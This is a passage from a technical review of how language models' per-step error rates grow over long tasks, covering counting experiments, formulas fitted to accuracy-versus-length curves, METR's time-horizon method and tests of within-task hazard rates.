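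|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 0.77% | 0.39% |
| Irrelevant text | 20 of 20 | 0.58% | 0.48% |
| Codes already seen | 20 of 20 | 0.57% | 0.19% |

The irrelevant text broke the counter in every run on both machines, while local processing barely changed. On the second machine, the counter was wrong in 5,072 of 8,000 answers. If the evaluator had marked each answer only as right or wrong, the irrelevant text would have appeared to ruin all of the model's work.

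The list of codes roughly halved the hazard of duplicate errors but broke the counter sooner, typically at step 18 instead of step 114. A follow-up test used a list in the same format with codes unrelated to the ledger. Over 200 steps, the unrelated list and the real one each broke the counter in 19 of 20 runs. The layout of the prompt may therefore matter more than the relevance of the added text, but the test was too small to settle this.

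Serval's first scoring program would have exaggerated the contrast between components. It gave each answer only one error label and checked the counter before the code and the sum. Once the counter went wrong, the program labelled every later answer a counter error, even if the sum was also wrong. After an outside review, Serval rescored all the runs with a separate mark for each component.

### Errors that persist until someone corrects them

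To see how the model kept count, Serval added 10 to the counter in one of the model's own answers in the history, at some point after step 100. In all 20 runs, the counter was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. The model was apparently adding one to the last number it had written, although Serval notes that several internal mechanisms could produce this behaviour.

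The test also shows that a step's score depends on what the evaluator compares it with. No later count matched the true number of records, but an evaluator that compared each one with the model's previous answer would mark them all correct.

In a harder version, Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record for 200 steps. The counter failed in 15 of 20 runs. It never failed when the true count appeared just before each message from the second step on, but it failed in 19 of 20 runs when neutral text of the same length replaced the count.

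A single reminder, given just after the first counter error, was less reliable. Of the fifteen runs with such an error, four kept the counter correct to the end after the reminder, and four recovered for at least five steps but later went wrong again. Five never recovered, one recovered only briefly, and one had its first error too late in the run to tell whether it would recover.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, found a much larger loss on more varied tasks. In 100-turn dialogues, three models tracked budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory containers or project milestones, and answered a question at every turn. In a second version, the model saw only the current message and a correct, program-supplied summary of the situation so far.

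| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | Correct summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

Harder questions do not explain the collapse, because it also occurred in dialogues where the questions stayed easy throughout. In those dialogues, accuracy after turn 20 was 10% to 14% with the full history and 82% to 86% with the summary. But the summary simultaneously shortened the prompt, removed the model's earlier replies and supplied the correct state, so the experiment can't show how much each change helped. Şenol also compared every answer with the truth, so a single mistake carried forward could count many times.

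A separate experiment tested how a model's earlier replies affect its accuracy, using 48 mathematics problems that the user revealed piece by piece. GPT-4o-mini solved 33 of them when its own replies stayed in the history and 43 when it saw only the user's messages. Removing the replies also shortened the prompt, which could explain part of the difference, but the conversations were already short, with at most nine turns.

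These models were weaker than today's leading ones and failed far more often than once in a thousand steps. Their results show that a growing history can cause large losses in accuracy, but not how quickly a very low error rate would rise. Serval's model was also small and did not use a thinking mode.

### When a model repairs its own errors

Multiplying step accuracies understates task accuracy when the model notices and repairs some of its errors. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability e, and the model repairs a share r of these errors before they affect anything else. If errors and repairs are independent, a task of n steps succeeds with probability

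(1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ

If a model makes errors on 1% of steps, repairing nine in ten of those errors raises the chance of completing 100 steps correctly from 37% to 90%. This has the same effect as raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9%.

Checking can also introduce errors. If the model wrongly changes a share f of its correct steps, the error rate after checking is

e × (1 − r) + (1 − e) × f

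Suppose the original error rate is 0.1%, and a check repairs 90% of errors but spoils 0.1% of correct steps. The final error rate is about 0.11%, slightly worse than with no check. A check can lower an already low error rate only if it almost never spoils correct steps.

Sinha and colleagues asked models to check their previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models that wrote out their steps did better at first, but the checks used so much text that the models ran out of room sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved. They often failed at the check itself, sometimes by making arithmetic errors while recalculating.

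Rechecking, like asking again, does little to correct systematic failures such as the one on 84 × 2/7. An early mistake in a chain of reasoning can also be hard to notice if the model commits to it and the later steps are consistent with it. Errors are easier to notice when the model is visibly uncertain, for example when it keeps switching between two answers.

Consistent answers are weak evidence that a long run is still correct. As Şenol's dialogues went on, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%. When the model answered the same turn three times, agreement between its answers fell only from 79% to 64%, and the wording of its reasoning became more similar. All three attempts used the same history, so they could all repeat a mistake in it. Comparing the answer with one based on a fresh summary would be a more independent check, if the summary was correct.

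### How to run such a test

An evaluator who wants to know how errors develop during a run can proceed as follows:

1. Score each component of a step separately, so that one error never hides another.
2. Compare each answer both with the result that follows from the model's previous answer and with the true result.
3. Keep the model's own outputs in the history. In a second set of runs, replace them with correct outputs to measure the effect of past errors.
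4. Divide the runs into segments, such as steps 1 to 100 and 101 to 200. For each segment, divide the number of first failures by the number of steps attempted in runs that had not yet failed.
5. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole runs.

The second step needs both comparisons because scoring only against the model's previous answer counts a repair as an error. In the running-total example, suppose the model writes 87 instead of 88 after "alarm", then writes 57 after "coach". The total has changed by −30 instead of −31, so the step counts as wrong even though 57 is correct. Comparing the new total with the true total as well identifies the step as a repair.

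The fourth step is to estimate the hazard. Serval's figure of 0.0019 for duplicates comes from 7 first errors in 3,713 steps, and the figure of 0.011 from 12 in 1,063. Runs that fail early are missing from the later segments, and if some runs are harder than others, the hard ones tend to fail first. This makes the later hazard look lower than it would for an average run. The measured hazard for duplicates rose despite this.

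Whole runs are the right unit for resampling because errors within a run are related. With 20 runs, the evaluator draws 20 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Serval found that the error rate after step 200 was 8.9 times the rate before it, with an interval from 5.2 to 22, when all duplicate errors were counted, including those within the same run.

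Resampling doesn't work when there are no errors, because every resample also has none and the interval shrinks to zero width. This happened with Serval when the reminder was repeated. An exact binomial interval based on the number of runs better reflects the uncertainty. For no failures in 20 runs, it extends from 0% to 17%.

Detecting a change in a rare error rate takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a hazard has doubled, an evaluator needs roughly 25 failures in the earlier segment and 50 in the later one. If each segment has 200 steps and the hazard starts at 1 in 10,000 steps, that takes about 1,250 runs of 400 steps, or about 12,500 runs if the hazard starts at 1 in 100,000.

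## Choosing a formula for accuracy against length

Many studies test a model on the same kind of task at many lengths, score only the final answer, and fit a formula to the share of correct answers at each length. Evaluators can then use the formula to estimate accuracy at untested lengths. These estimates are fairly reliable where successes and failures are both common, but much less so for short tasks, where errors are rare and formulas that look alike elsewhere can give enormously different estimates.

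### Testing the independent-step model

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested up to five models on three tasks, without access to tools:

- **Letter replacement.** The model replaces every letter with the next one in a short alphabet, and the last letter with the first. With the alphabet ABCD, ADBAA becomes BACBB.
- **Addition.** The model adds two numbers with the same number of digits.
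- **Pauli strings.** The model multiplies two strings of the symbols I, X, Y and Z, which stand for operators in quantum mechanics. Each pair of symbols gives a new symbol and a factor of 1, −1, i or −i, and the model must also multiply all the factors together.

They usually posed 100 problems at each length, ten to a prompt. Answers in the same reply tended to succeed or fail together, with design effects from 1.0 to 5.9. In the worst case, 100 Pauli problems gave as much information as 17 independent ones.

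If every step succeeds independently with the same probability, the negative logarithm of task accuracy grows in proportion to length. It grew faster than that in all 19 curves that Hou and colleagues measured. They compared formulas using a score that penalises both poor fit and extra parameters. The formula that assumes independent steps scored worse than their preferred formula by 35 to 1,600 points, and a gap of 10 usually counts as decisive.

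A simpler check is the width of the drop in accuracy, measured as the distance between the lengths at which accuracy is 80% and 20%. Under the independent-step model, this width is always twice the 50% horizon, because ln(0.8) − ln(0.2) = ln(4) = 2 × ln(2). The measured widths were only 0.61 to 1.55 times the 50% horizon.

Hou and colleagues conclude that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. Scores for whole answers can't establish this, because the same curve would appear if errors were independent but every step were harder in a longer task, for example because the model had more text to search. The curve does show that the error rate per step rises with length, whichever explanation is right. Differences in difficulty between problems of the same length can't explain the curve, because they would make accuracy fall more slowly than the independent-step model predicts.

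The table gives some of the 50% horizons, in letters, digits or symbols.

| Task | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter replacement (13-letter alphabet) | 167 | 55 | 21 | 16 | 10 |
| Addition | not tested | 73 | 344 | 244 | 79 |
| Pauli strings | not tested | not tested | 89 | not tested | 32 |

Grok 4 could replace more than twice as many letters as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but could only add numbers about a fifth as long as those Gemini could add. A model's horizon on one repetitive task is therefore a poor guide to its horizon on another.

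### Four laws that fit the same curves

Hou and colleagues fitted four two-parameter laws to each curve. The last column gives the error rate that each law implies when n, the number of steps, is small.

| Law | Task accuracy at n steps | Error rate on short tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Double-exponential | exp(−b × n × gⁿ⁻¹) | about b × n |
| Quadratic | exp(−u × n − v × n²) | about u × n, or v × n² if u is zero |
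| Stretched exponential | exp(−(n/n₀)ᵐ) | about (n/n₀)ᵐ |
| Logistic | 1 / (1 + exp((n − n₀)/w)) | above zero even for a task of no steps |

They prefer the double-exponential law. In this law, b is approximately the error rate on a one-step task, and each step added to the task multiplies the error rate per step by g. If g is 1.02, the error rate per step is about seven times as high in a 100-step task as in a one-step task. If g is exactly 1, the law reduces to the independent-step model. The fitted values of g ranged from 1.003 to 1.10.

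No law scored best on all 19 curves. The stretched exponential came first on 14, the double-exponential on three and the logistic on two. The quadratic law never came first, but it beat the double-exponential on 14 curves. Some of the gaps in score were well above 10 points, so the choice of law does matter for the fit to individual curves. It hardly affected the characteristic length at which accuracy collapses, which Hou and colleagues report as the 50% horizon. The four estimates of this length typically agreed to within 6%, and always to within 15%.

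Theory doesn't settle which formula to use either. Hou and colleagues propose a model borrowed from the physics of magnets, in which success at each position influences success at every other position with random strength. This model gives the quadratic law to a first approximation. It produces a sharp drop in accuracy only if the influence between two positions stays equally strong as the task gets longer. Hou and colleagues assume this, but physicists normally use a scaling under which the drop disappears.

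A different argument also leads to the quadratic law. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, assume that the error rate per step rises in a straight line as the model works through a task. Adding up a steadily rising rate gives a term in n². They tested GPT-4o on 5,000 puzzles in which it had to rearrange items by swapping neighbours, with shortest solutions of 1 to 60 moves. The fitted error rate starts at 2% per step and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each step, so accuracy is roughly

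exp(−0.02 × n − 0.0005 × n²)

This puts the 50% horizon at about 22 moves and the 95% horizon at only 2.4. A constant error rate did not fit the data here either. But the model had to find the moves as well as carry them out, so some of the decline may come from poor planning. Guo and colleagues also estimated the error rates from final accuracy rather than measuring them at each step.

### Errors that build up to a threshold

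Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, start from how a language model works inside. Before choosing each token, the model combines information from earlier tokens, using a mechanism called attention to decide how much each one contributes. In a repetitive task, only a few earlier tokens matter at each step. The derivation assumes that the model also gives a little attention to irrelevant ones, and has five steps:

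1. An ideal network could do the task perfectly. The real model behaves like a copy of this network with slightly wrong settings.
2. Because of the wrong settings, irrelevant tokens add small errors to the internal result from which the model chooses its next token.
3. The model chooses a wrong token when the combined error exceeds a threshold τ.
4. The whole answer is correct if the largest combined error at any point stays below the threshold. This avoids the assumption that errors at different tokens are independent.
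5. The largest error has q components, one for each direction in which the model could plausibly go wrong. Over all inputs of the same length, each component follows a bell curve centred on zero, with variance σ² × n^(2α).

The exponent α describes how the small errors add up. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel and the variance grows in proportion to n, so α is ½. If they are all in the same direction, the total error grows in proportion to n and the variance in proportion to n², so α is 1.

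Task accuracy is then the chance that the sum of the q squared components stays below τ². Statisticians know the distribution of such a sum as the chi-squared distribution, and it gives

accuracy = γ(q/2, q / (2 × r × n^(2α))) / Γ(q/2)

Here γ(x, y) is the incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^(x−1) × e^(−t) from 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. The noise rate r equals q × σ²/τ². It measures the size of the internal errors relative to the threshold, not the per-step error rate.

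The formula is much simpler when q is 2 and α is 1:

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × n²))

The 50% horizon is then 1/√(r × ln 2). Halving the noise rate lengthens the horizon by about 41%, whereas halving the per-step error rate in the independent-step model doubles it.

For very long tasks, the upper limit y of the integral is close to zero, so e^(−t) is close to 1 throughout and the integral is approximately y^(q/2) / (q/2). Since y is proportional to n^(−2α), accuracy falls as

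n^(−2α × q/2) = n^(−αq)

The main text of the paper gives the exponent as −2αq, but its appendix also gives −αq. If α is 1 and q is 2, doubling the length of a very long task divides accuracy by four. Under the independent-step model, doubling the length squares the accuracy, which is a far larger loss once accuracy is low.

As tasks get shorter, the error rate given by the formula falls faster than any power of n. Internal errors still occur, but they are too small to cross the threshold, and choosing a definite token removes them before the next step.

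The derivation also implies that failures are systematic, because only the input determines whether the error crosses the threshold. Running the failed inputs again would test this, but Raju and Netrapalli used a different prompt each time, so their data can't show whether the same prompt would fail again.

### How well the gamma formula fits

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with thinking switched on. They used about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 for each model at each length, on eight tasks:

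- reversing a list
- repeatedly multiplying a number by one digit and adding another
- choosing the items in a list with the largest sum, without choosing two neighbours
- listing the first moves of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks
- adding decimal numbers
- adding decimal numbers by a prescribed method
- adding binary numbers
- multiplying 7,869 by a longer number.

The prompts for the item-choosing task and the Tower of Hanoi included a complete method. Accuracy still collapsed on long tasks and followed the formula. Raju and Netrapalli take this as evidence that small errors accumulate and that reasoning has not broken down.

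The formula described most of the 24 curves well, but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would violate the first assumption in the derivation. When they prompted the model to split the numbers into digits, pair them, add each pair and carry, the results fitted the formula. This supports their explanation, although the prompt also changed the task.

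An attempt to reduce the errors provides better evidence for the proposed mechanism. Raju and Netrapalli prompted Flash to label each digit with a power of x during multiplication, to make the relevant digits easier to find. The fitted noise rate fell from 0.022 to 0.0038, and the 50% horizon implied by the fit rose from about 8 digits to 17. With these labels, Flash was more accurate than Pro with the ordinary prompt.

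The two parameters are harder to interpret. If q counted the plausible wrong answers, we would expect it to depend mainly on the task, but on the multiply-and-add task the fitted q was 13.9 for Flash, 2.8 for DeepSeek and 1.0 for Pro. Nor can q be a count for Pro on addition by the prescribed method, where it was 0.56.

The data also do not determine α. Averaged over all tasks and models, α = ½ and α = 1 fitted equally well, and the best single value was 0.74. Raju and Netrapalli chose 1 because it gives smaller values of q that are easier to interpret.

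Repetitive tasks can also have much sharper drops in accuracy than any of these. In the counting tests of Dai and Fan, accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range of lengths only a tenth of the model's counting capacity. With α at 1, the gamma formula would need a q of about 140 to produce a drop this sharp.

Even the 50% horizon depends heavily on how researchers run the test. On addition, the parameters that Raju and Netrapalli fitted for Gemini 2.5 Flash imply a horizon of about 20 digits, compared with 79 in the experiments of Hou and colleagues. The two studies used different prompts, and Hou and colleagues put ten problems in each of theirs, but neither study shows what caused the fourfold difference.

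### When only a few tokens carry risk

All these formulas let the error rate per step rise with length. The two-rate model of Arbuzov and colleagues does the opposite, because it assumes that most tokens become almost free of risk as context accumulates. If k of the n tokens in a text are key tokens, which depend on distant context, then

accuracy ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_other)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key and e_other are the error rates of key tokens and of all other tokens. When e_other is close to zero, the result depends on how k grows with length. If k grows with the logarithm of n, accuracy falls as a power of n. If it grows with the square root of n, accuracy follows a stretched exponential with an exponent of ½. If k stops growing because the text needs only a fixed number of important decisions, accuracy levels off.

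Arbuzov and colleagues did not fit any of these cases to data. They rely partly on a method that compresses a model's stored context by 99% while losing less than 1.5% of accuracy. That result suggests that the model needs only a small part of the context, but it doesn't show how often the model makes mistakes with that part.

*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) refines the model by dividing key tokens into easy and hard ones, with nearly all the risk in the hard ones. It leaves the share of hard tokens as an unknown. Existing catalogues of errors record the kinds of mistakes models make, but not how many decisions carried a high risk of a mistake.

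The two-rate model may suit ordinary prose, where many words are predictable from their neighbours. It doesn't help with letter replacement or addition, where every letter or digit matters. The number of key tokens in these tasks grows in proportion to length, so the model reduces to the independent-step model that Hou and colleagues rejected.

### One horizon, very different rare error rates

Suppose that a model completes 50% of 100-step tasks, and an evaluator wants its error rate on 10-step tasks. Three of the laws need no further information once their remaining settings are fixed:

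- **Independent steps.** Accuracy at n steps is 0.5^(n/100). At 10 steps this is 0.5^0.1, or 93.3%, so the error rate is 6.7%.
- **Purely quadratic exponent.** Accuracy is 0.5^((n/100)²). At 10 steps this is 0.5^0.01, or 99.31%, so the error rate is 0.69%.
- **Gamma formula with q = 2 and α = 1.** The error rate is 0.5^((100/n)²). At 10 steps this is 0.5^100, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, which is practically zero.

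The table adds other laws with the same 50% horizon. The two double-exponential rows use the gentlest and sharpest shapes that Hou and colleagues found, scaled to a horizon of 100 steps.

| Law | Error rate at 10 steps | Accuracy at 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Key tokens growing with √n | 20% | 38% |
| Independent steps | 6.7% | 25% |
| Double-exponential, gentlest shape | 5.6% | 18% |
| Double-exponential, sharpest shape | 1.0% | 0.0007% |
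| Purely quadratic | 0.69% | 6.3% |
| Gamma, q = 2 and α = 1 | practically zero | 16% |

The purely quadratic law and the gamma formula look similar where most of the data are. Accuracy falls from 80% to 20% over 96 steps under the quadratic law and over 111 steps under the gamma formula. But at 10 steps, the quadratic law predicts about seven errors per thousand tasks, while the gamma formula predicts that nobody will ever see an error.

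Adding a small linear term to the quadratic law also changes the error rate it predicts for short tasks. If the 50% horizon is 100 steps and the linear term contributes a tenth of the exponent there, the error rate at 10 steps nearly doubles, from 0.69% to 1.3%. In the fit by Guo and colleagues, the linear term contributes about 64% of the exponent at the 50% horizon. With that share and the same 100-step horizon, the error rate at 10 steps would be 4.6%.

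The gamma formula is just as sensitive to α. With α at ½ and q at 6, accuracy falls from 80% to 20% over about 112 steps, almost exactly as with α at 1 and q at 2. But the error rate at 10 steps is about one in a billion with the first settings and 8 × 10⁻³¹ with the second. A good fit near the 50% horizon therefore barely constrains how rare the rarest errors are, although nobody could measure either of these rates.

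### What 200 runs can show about short tasks

By the rule of three, 100 runs without a failure give an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate, and 200 runs give about 1.5%. With the largest design effect in the study by Hou and colleagues, the bound from 100 runs would rise to about 16%.

A test of 200 ten-step tasks could easily detect the 6.7% error rate that the independent-step model predicts, because that rate would produce about 13 failures. The test could not reliably distinguish the purely quadratic law from the gamma formula, because the gamma formula predicts that all 200 tasks would succeed and the quadratic law gives a 25% chance of the same result.

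Testing at 25 steps would distinguish these two, because the quadratic law gives an error rate of 4.2% there and the gamma formula gives about 1 in 65,000. However, a stretched exponential with an exponent of 3 gives 1.1% at 25 steps, which 200 runs could miss, and 0.07% at 10 steps, which 200 runs would almost certainly miss. Pooling ten neighbouring lengths would provide 2,000 runs and lower the bound to about 0.15%, but would make it harder to see how the error rate changes with length.

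Excluding unreadable replies could hide rare errors here too. Raju and Netrapalli discarded about 1% of replies because their software could not extract an answer. Hou and colleagues excluded up to 9% of batches for a similar reason, mostly at long lengths.

One result suggests that the gamma formula underestimates error rates on short tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash made more errors when reversing short lists than the fitted formula predicted. The fitted parameters put its 50% horizon at about 66 items and imply fewer than one error in 10 million lists of 20 items, so even one failure in 200 lists of that length would be far above the predicted rate.

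A likely explanation is that models also make occasional slips unrelated to accumulated error, as in the counting tests. Suppose a model follows the gamma formula but also has a constant 1 in 10,000 chance of a slip at each step. At 100 steps, the slips lower accuracy from 50% to 49.5%, which a test of 200 runs could not detect. At 10 steps, they produce an error rate of 0.1% and account for essentially all the errors. The formula would therefore fit the long tasks well but predict almost none of the errors on the short ones.

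When the 50% horizon falls between tested lengths, an evaluator can therefore estimate it with any law that fits well, and can fit several to see how much the estimate varies. Hou and colleagues did not test the gamma formula, and Raju and Netrapalli did not test the four laws above. Both groups have published their data, so anyone could compare all five formulas on the same results.

The only way to measure a low error rate on short tasks is to run many of them. Ruling out an error rate of 0.69% takes about 430 runs without a failure. About 1,750 runs give an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 0.69% from one of 1.3%, which is the difference the small linear term makes.

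## What success rates on tasks of different lengths can show

Letter replacement and long addition have an obvious length, because each problem repeats the same step. Most work that people give to AI agents has no such step, so researchers measure its length by the time a skilled person needs to do it. Tasks measured this way differ in content as well as length. If an agent fails more often on long tasks, errors may be accumulating during the run, or the long tasks may be harder from the start.

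### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests financial trades takes 8 hours.

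The measurement has three stages:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable timing.
2. An AI agent attempts each task about eight times. Software marks each run as a success or a failure, and ignores how long the agent took.
3. Researchers fit a curve to the agent's success rate at each length, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

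The curve has two parameters:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. The curve is called log-logistic because it is an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of t. Each doubling of the task length multiplies the odds of failure by 2^β. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 1 would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of 4-hour tasks.

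A horizon depends on whose time researchers measure and on the kind of work. On real problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. METR (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. It also gives the usual error in a horizon as about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models, which succeed on most of the available tasks.

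### Why the published horizons stop at 80%

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. A constant hazard would make them only 3.1 times shorter. On METR's curve the ratio is 4^(1/β), where β is the slope. Ratios of 4 to 6 therefore correspond to slopes from 1 down to about 0.77.

Small choices in curve fitting affect the slope. METR's original program penalized steep curves, a common precaution against overfitting limited data. METR (2026) found that the penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow and had generally lowered the 80% horizons. It had also raised the 50% horizons of strong models, which exaggerated the gap between their 50% and 80% horizons.

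Kwa and colleagues did not report 95% horizons because their dataset was too small. Measuring a 95% horizon would require many tasks of about the right length that represent the work being studied and are scored with almost no errors. If 2% of the tasks at some length were broken, even a perfect agent would score only 98% on them and would appear to fall short of 99% reliability at that length.

The suite contains 66 tasks that take a person 30 seconds or less, and several models solved practically all of them. Even if those tasks were a random sample of such work, solving all 66 would show only that a model's failure rate on such work is below about 4.4%.

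### The half-life debate

Ord proposed the constant hazard in 2025 after drawing exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. The exponential curves fitted about as well as METR's, with one parameter instead of two. Ord explained this by describing long tasks as chains of subtasks, as in the independent-step model.

The people whom METR timed did not follow this pattern. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to 0.4% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. (Ord's text gives 6.25% for 12 hours, which is the prediction for 6 hours, so the discrepancy is larger than he stated.) Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the curve may look flatter because it pools people of different ability.

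*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an alternative that needs no hazard accumulating during the run. It treats the length of a task as a difficulty rating, like a chess player's rating, so a 4-hour task is a stronger opponent than a 1-hour task. In a Bradley–Terry model, a player with strength h beats one with strength t with probability h/(h + t), which is METR's curve with a slope of 1.

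In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard by fitting the more flexible Weibull curve, which has the same formula as the stretched exponential:

success rate = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The scale s sets how long tasks can be before the agent usually fails. The hazard stays constant during a task if the shape κ is 1, rises if κ is above 1 and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. The hazard at minute 100 is about a sixth of the hazard at minute 1 if κ is 0.6, and about an eighteenth if κ is 0.37.

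This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life". He was persuaded because the curve's shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone was not enough to persuade him, since a more flexible curve always fits at least as well. If the hazard falls, agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones.

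However, the Weibull curve did not fit better than METR's curve. Of the 14 AI models that Hamilton compared, each curve was the better fit for seven, and METR's fitted slightly better in a combined analysis. METR's curve also implies a falling hazard if we read it as a survival curve. With a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 1, the hazard is 1/60 per minute at the start and 1/120 after an hour. Both curves describe all the tasks pooled together, so they don't show whether the hazard falls during any individual task.

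### How unequal tasks imitate a falling hazard

Ord had raised the problem in a footnote to his 2025 paper. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the hazard rate for the whole collection will fall over time even if each task's hazard rate is constant.

Suppose half the tasks at every length have a hazard of 0.01 per minute and the other half 0.1 per minute. The table gives the success rate for each group and for the two groups pooled. The last column gives the hazard an evaluator would infer from the pooled success rates.

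| Task length | Easier tasks | Harder tasks | All tasks | Pooled hazard per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.055 |
| 10 minutes | 90% | 37% | 64% | 0.036 |
| 30 minutes | 74% | 5% | 40% | 0.016 |
| 60 minutes | 55% | 0.2% | 28% | 0.010 |

At the start, the pooled hazard is the average of the hazards for the easier and harder tasks. By minute 30, nearly all the runs on harder tasks have failed, and only 6% of the surviving runs are on them, so the pooled hazard is close to that of the easier tasks. A Weibull curve through the pooled success rates at 10 and 60 minutes has a shape parameter of 0.58. This is close to the values Hamilton found for AI models, although no task in the example has a falling hazard.

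METR's tasks vary a lot in difficulty at the same length. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) modelled the difficulty of each task as an average for its length plus a random part, and found that a sizeable share of tasks were as hard for AI models as typical tasks 22 times as long.

This variation also affects what an 80% horizon means. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at a typical task of some length. Suppose also that a third of the tasks of that length are typical, a third have odds of success 16 times better, and a third have odds 16 times worse. The chances are then 80%, 98% and 20%, which average 66%. The agent's 80% horizon is therefore shorter for a randomly chosen task than for a typical one.

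For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on typical tasks and 0.8 minutes on randomly chosen ones. METR's estimate was 15 minutes. Moss first argued that METR had measured performance on typical tasks and so overstated what models could do by about a factor of ten. METR researchers replied that their curve uses the results of all tasks at each length, so it already includes the unusually hard ones. Moss withdrew the claim about METR's method but not the 0.8-minute estimate.

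A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the leading AI models. He suspected that Moss's figures were low because they included tasks whose human completion times were only estimated. Errors in those estimates look like differences in difficulty. Even for 80% horizons, careful analyses of nearly the same data can differ more than tenfold.

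Nguyen and Fithian found another irregularity when they let the relationship between human time and difficulty curve instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Average difficulty rose steadily with human time at most lengths but barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. An increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Their curves predicted results on held-out families of tasks better than a straight line did on all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain in accuracy was for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

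The flat stretch is hard to reconcile with a half-life. Under a constant hazard, a 30-minute task has 15 times the cumulative hazard of a 2-minute task, yet AI models succeeded at about the same rate on both.

### What a second run of the same task adds

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a preprint from November 2026, turns the footnote into a theorem. Zhao gives each task its own multiplier Z, which makes it riskier or safer than others of the same length, and assumes that the hazard of every task changes in the same way over time:

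chance of success on one task = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

The shape k describes the hazard within a task, unlike Hamilton's κ, which describes the pooled curve. Zhao proves that any k of at least β can produce a METR curve with slope β, given the right mix of multipliers. A slope of 0.8 therefore fits a falling hazard (k = 0.8), a constant one (k = 1) and a steeply rising one (k = 2) equally well. Timing more tasks would not distinguish them, because all three can produce exactly the same curve.

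Unequal difficulty can make a hazard appear to fall but not to rise, so if the slope is above 1, the hazard within tasks must rise at least part of the time. The slope is above 1 only if the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, which an evaluator can check quickly.

Repeated runs provide the missing information. If each 30-minute task in the two groups is run twice, the chance that both runs succeed is 0.74², or 55%, on an easier task and 0.05², or 0.25%, on a harder one. The average is 28%, the same as the success rate of single runs on 60-minute tasks. The two rates match because, under a constant hazard, two 30-minute runs are exactly as likely to be free of errors as one 60-minute run. This holds for every task, so it also holds for any mixture of tasks.

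If the hazard rises within a task, the second half hour of a 60-minute run is more dangerous than the first, so two 30-minute runs are safer than one of 60. If the hazard falls, they are riskier. In Zhao's model, two runs of length t are as likely to succeed as one run of length

2^(1/k) × t

Two 30-minute runs both succeed as often as a single run of 42 minutes if k is 2, 60 minutes if k is 1, and 71 minutes if k is 0.8. The quantity to estimate is 1/k, the number of doublings in task length between the curve for one run and the curve for two. It is 1 for a constant hazard, below 1 for a rising hazard and above 1 for a falling one. Zhao also proves, without assuming the Weibull formula, that if the average hazard never rises over a task, the two curves are at least one doubling apart at every length.

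### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data, one with 170 tasks and a later one with 228. In the main analyses, no AI model had a 95% interval for 1/k entirely above 1. The repeated runs therefore give no evidence of a falling hazard, though they do not rule one out.

For the leading models, with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, many intervals were entirely below 1, which points to a rising hazard. The table gives the number of such intervals under three choices of data.

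| Data used | Earlier release | Later release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
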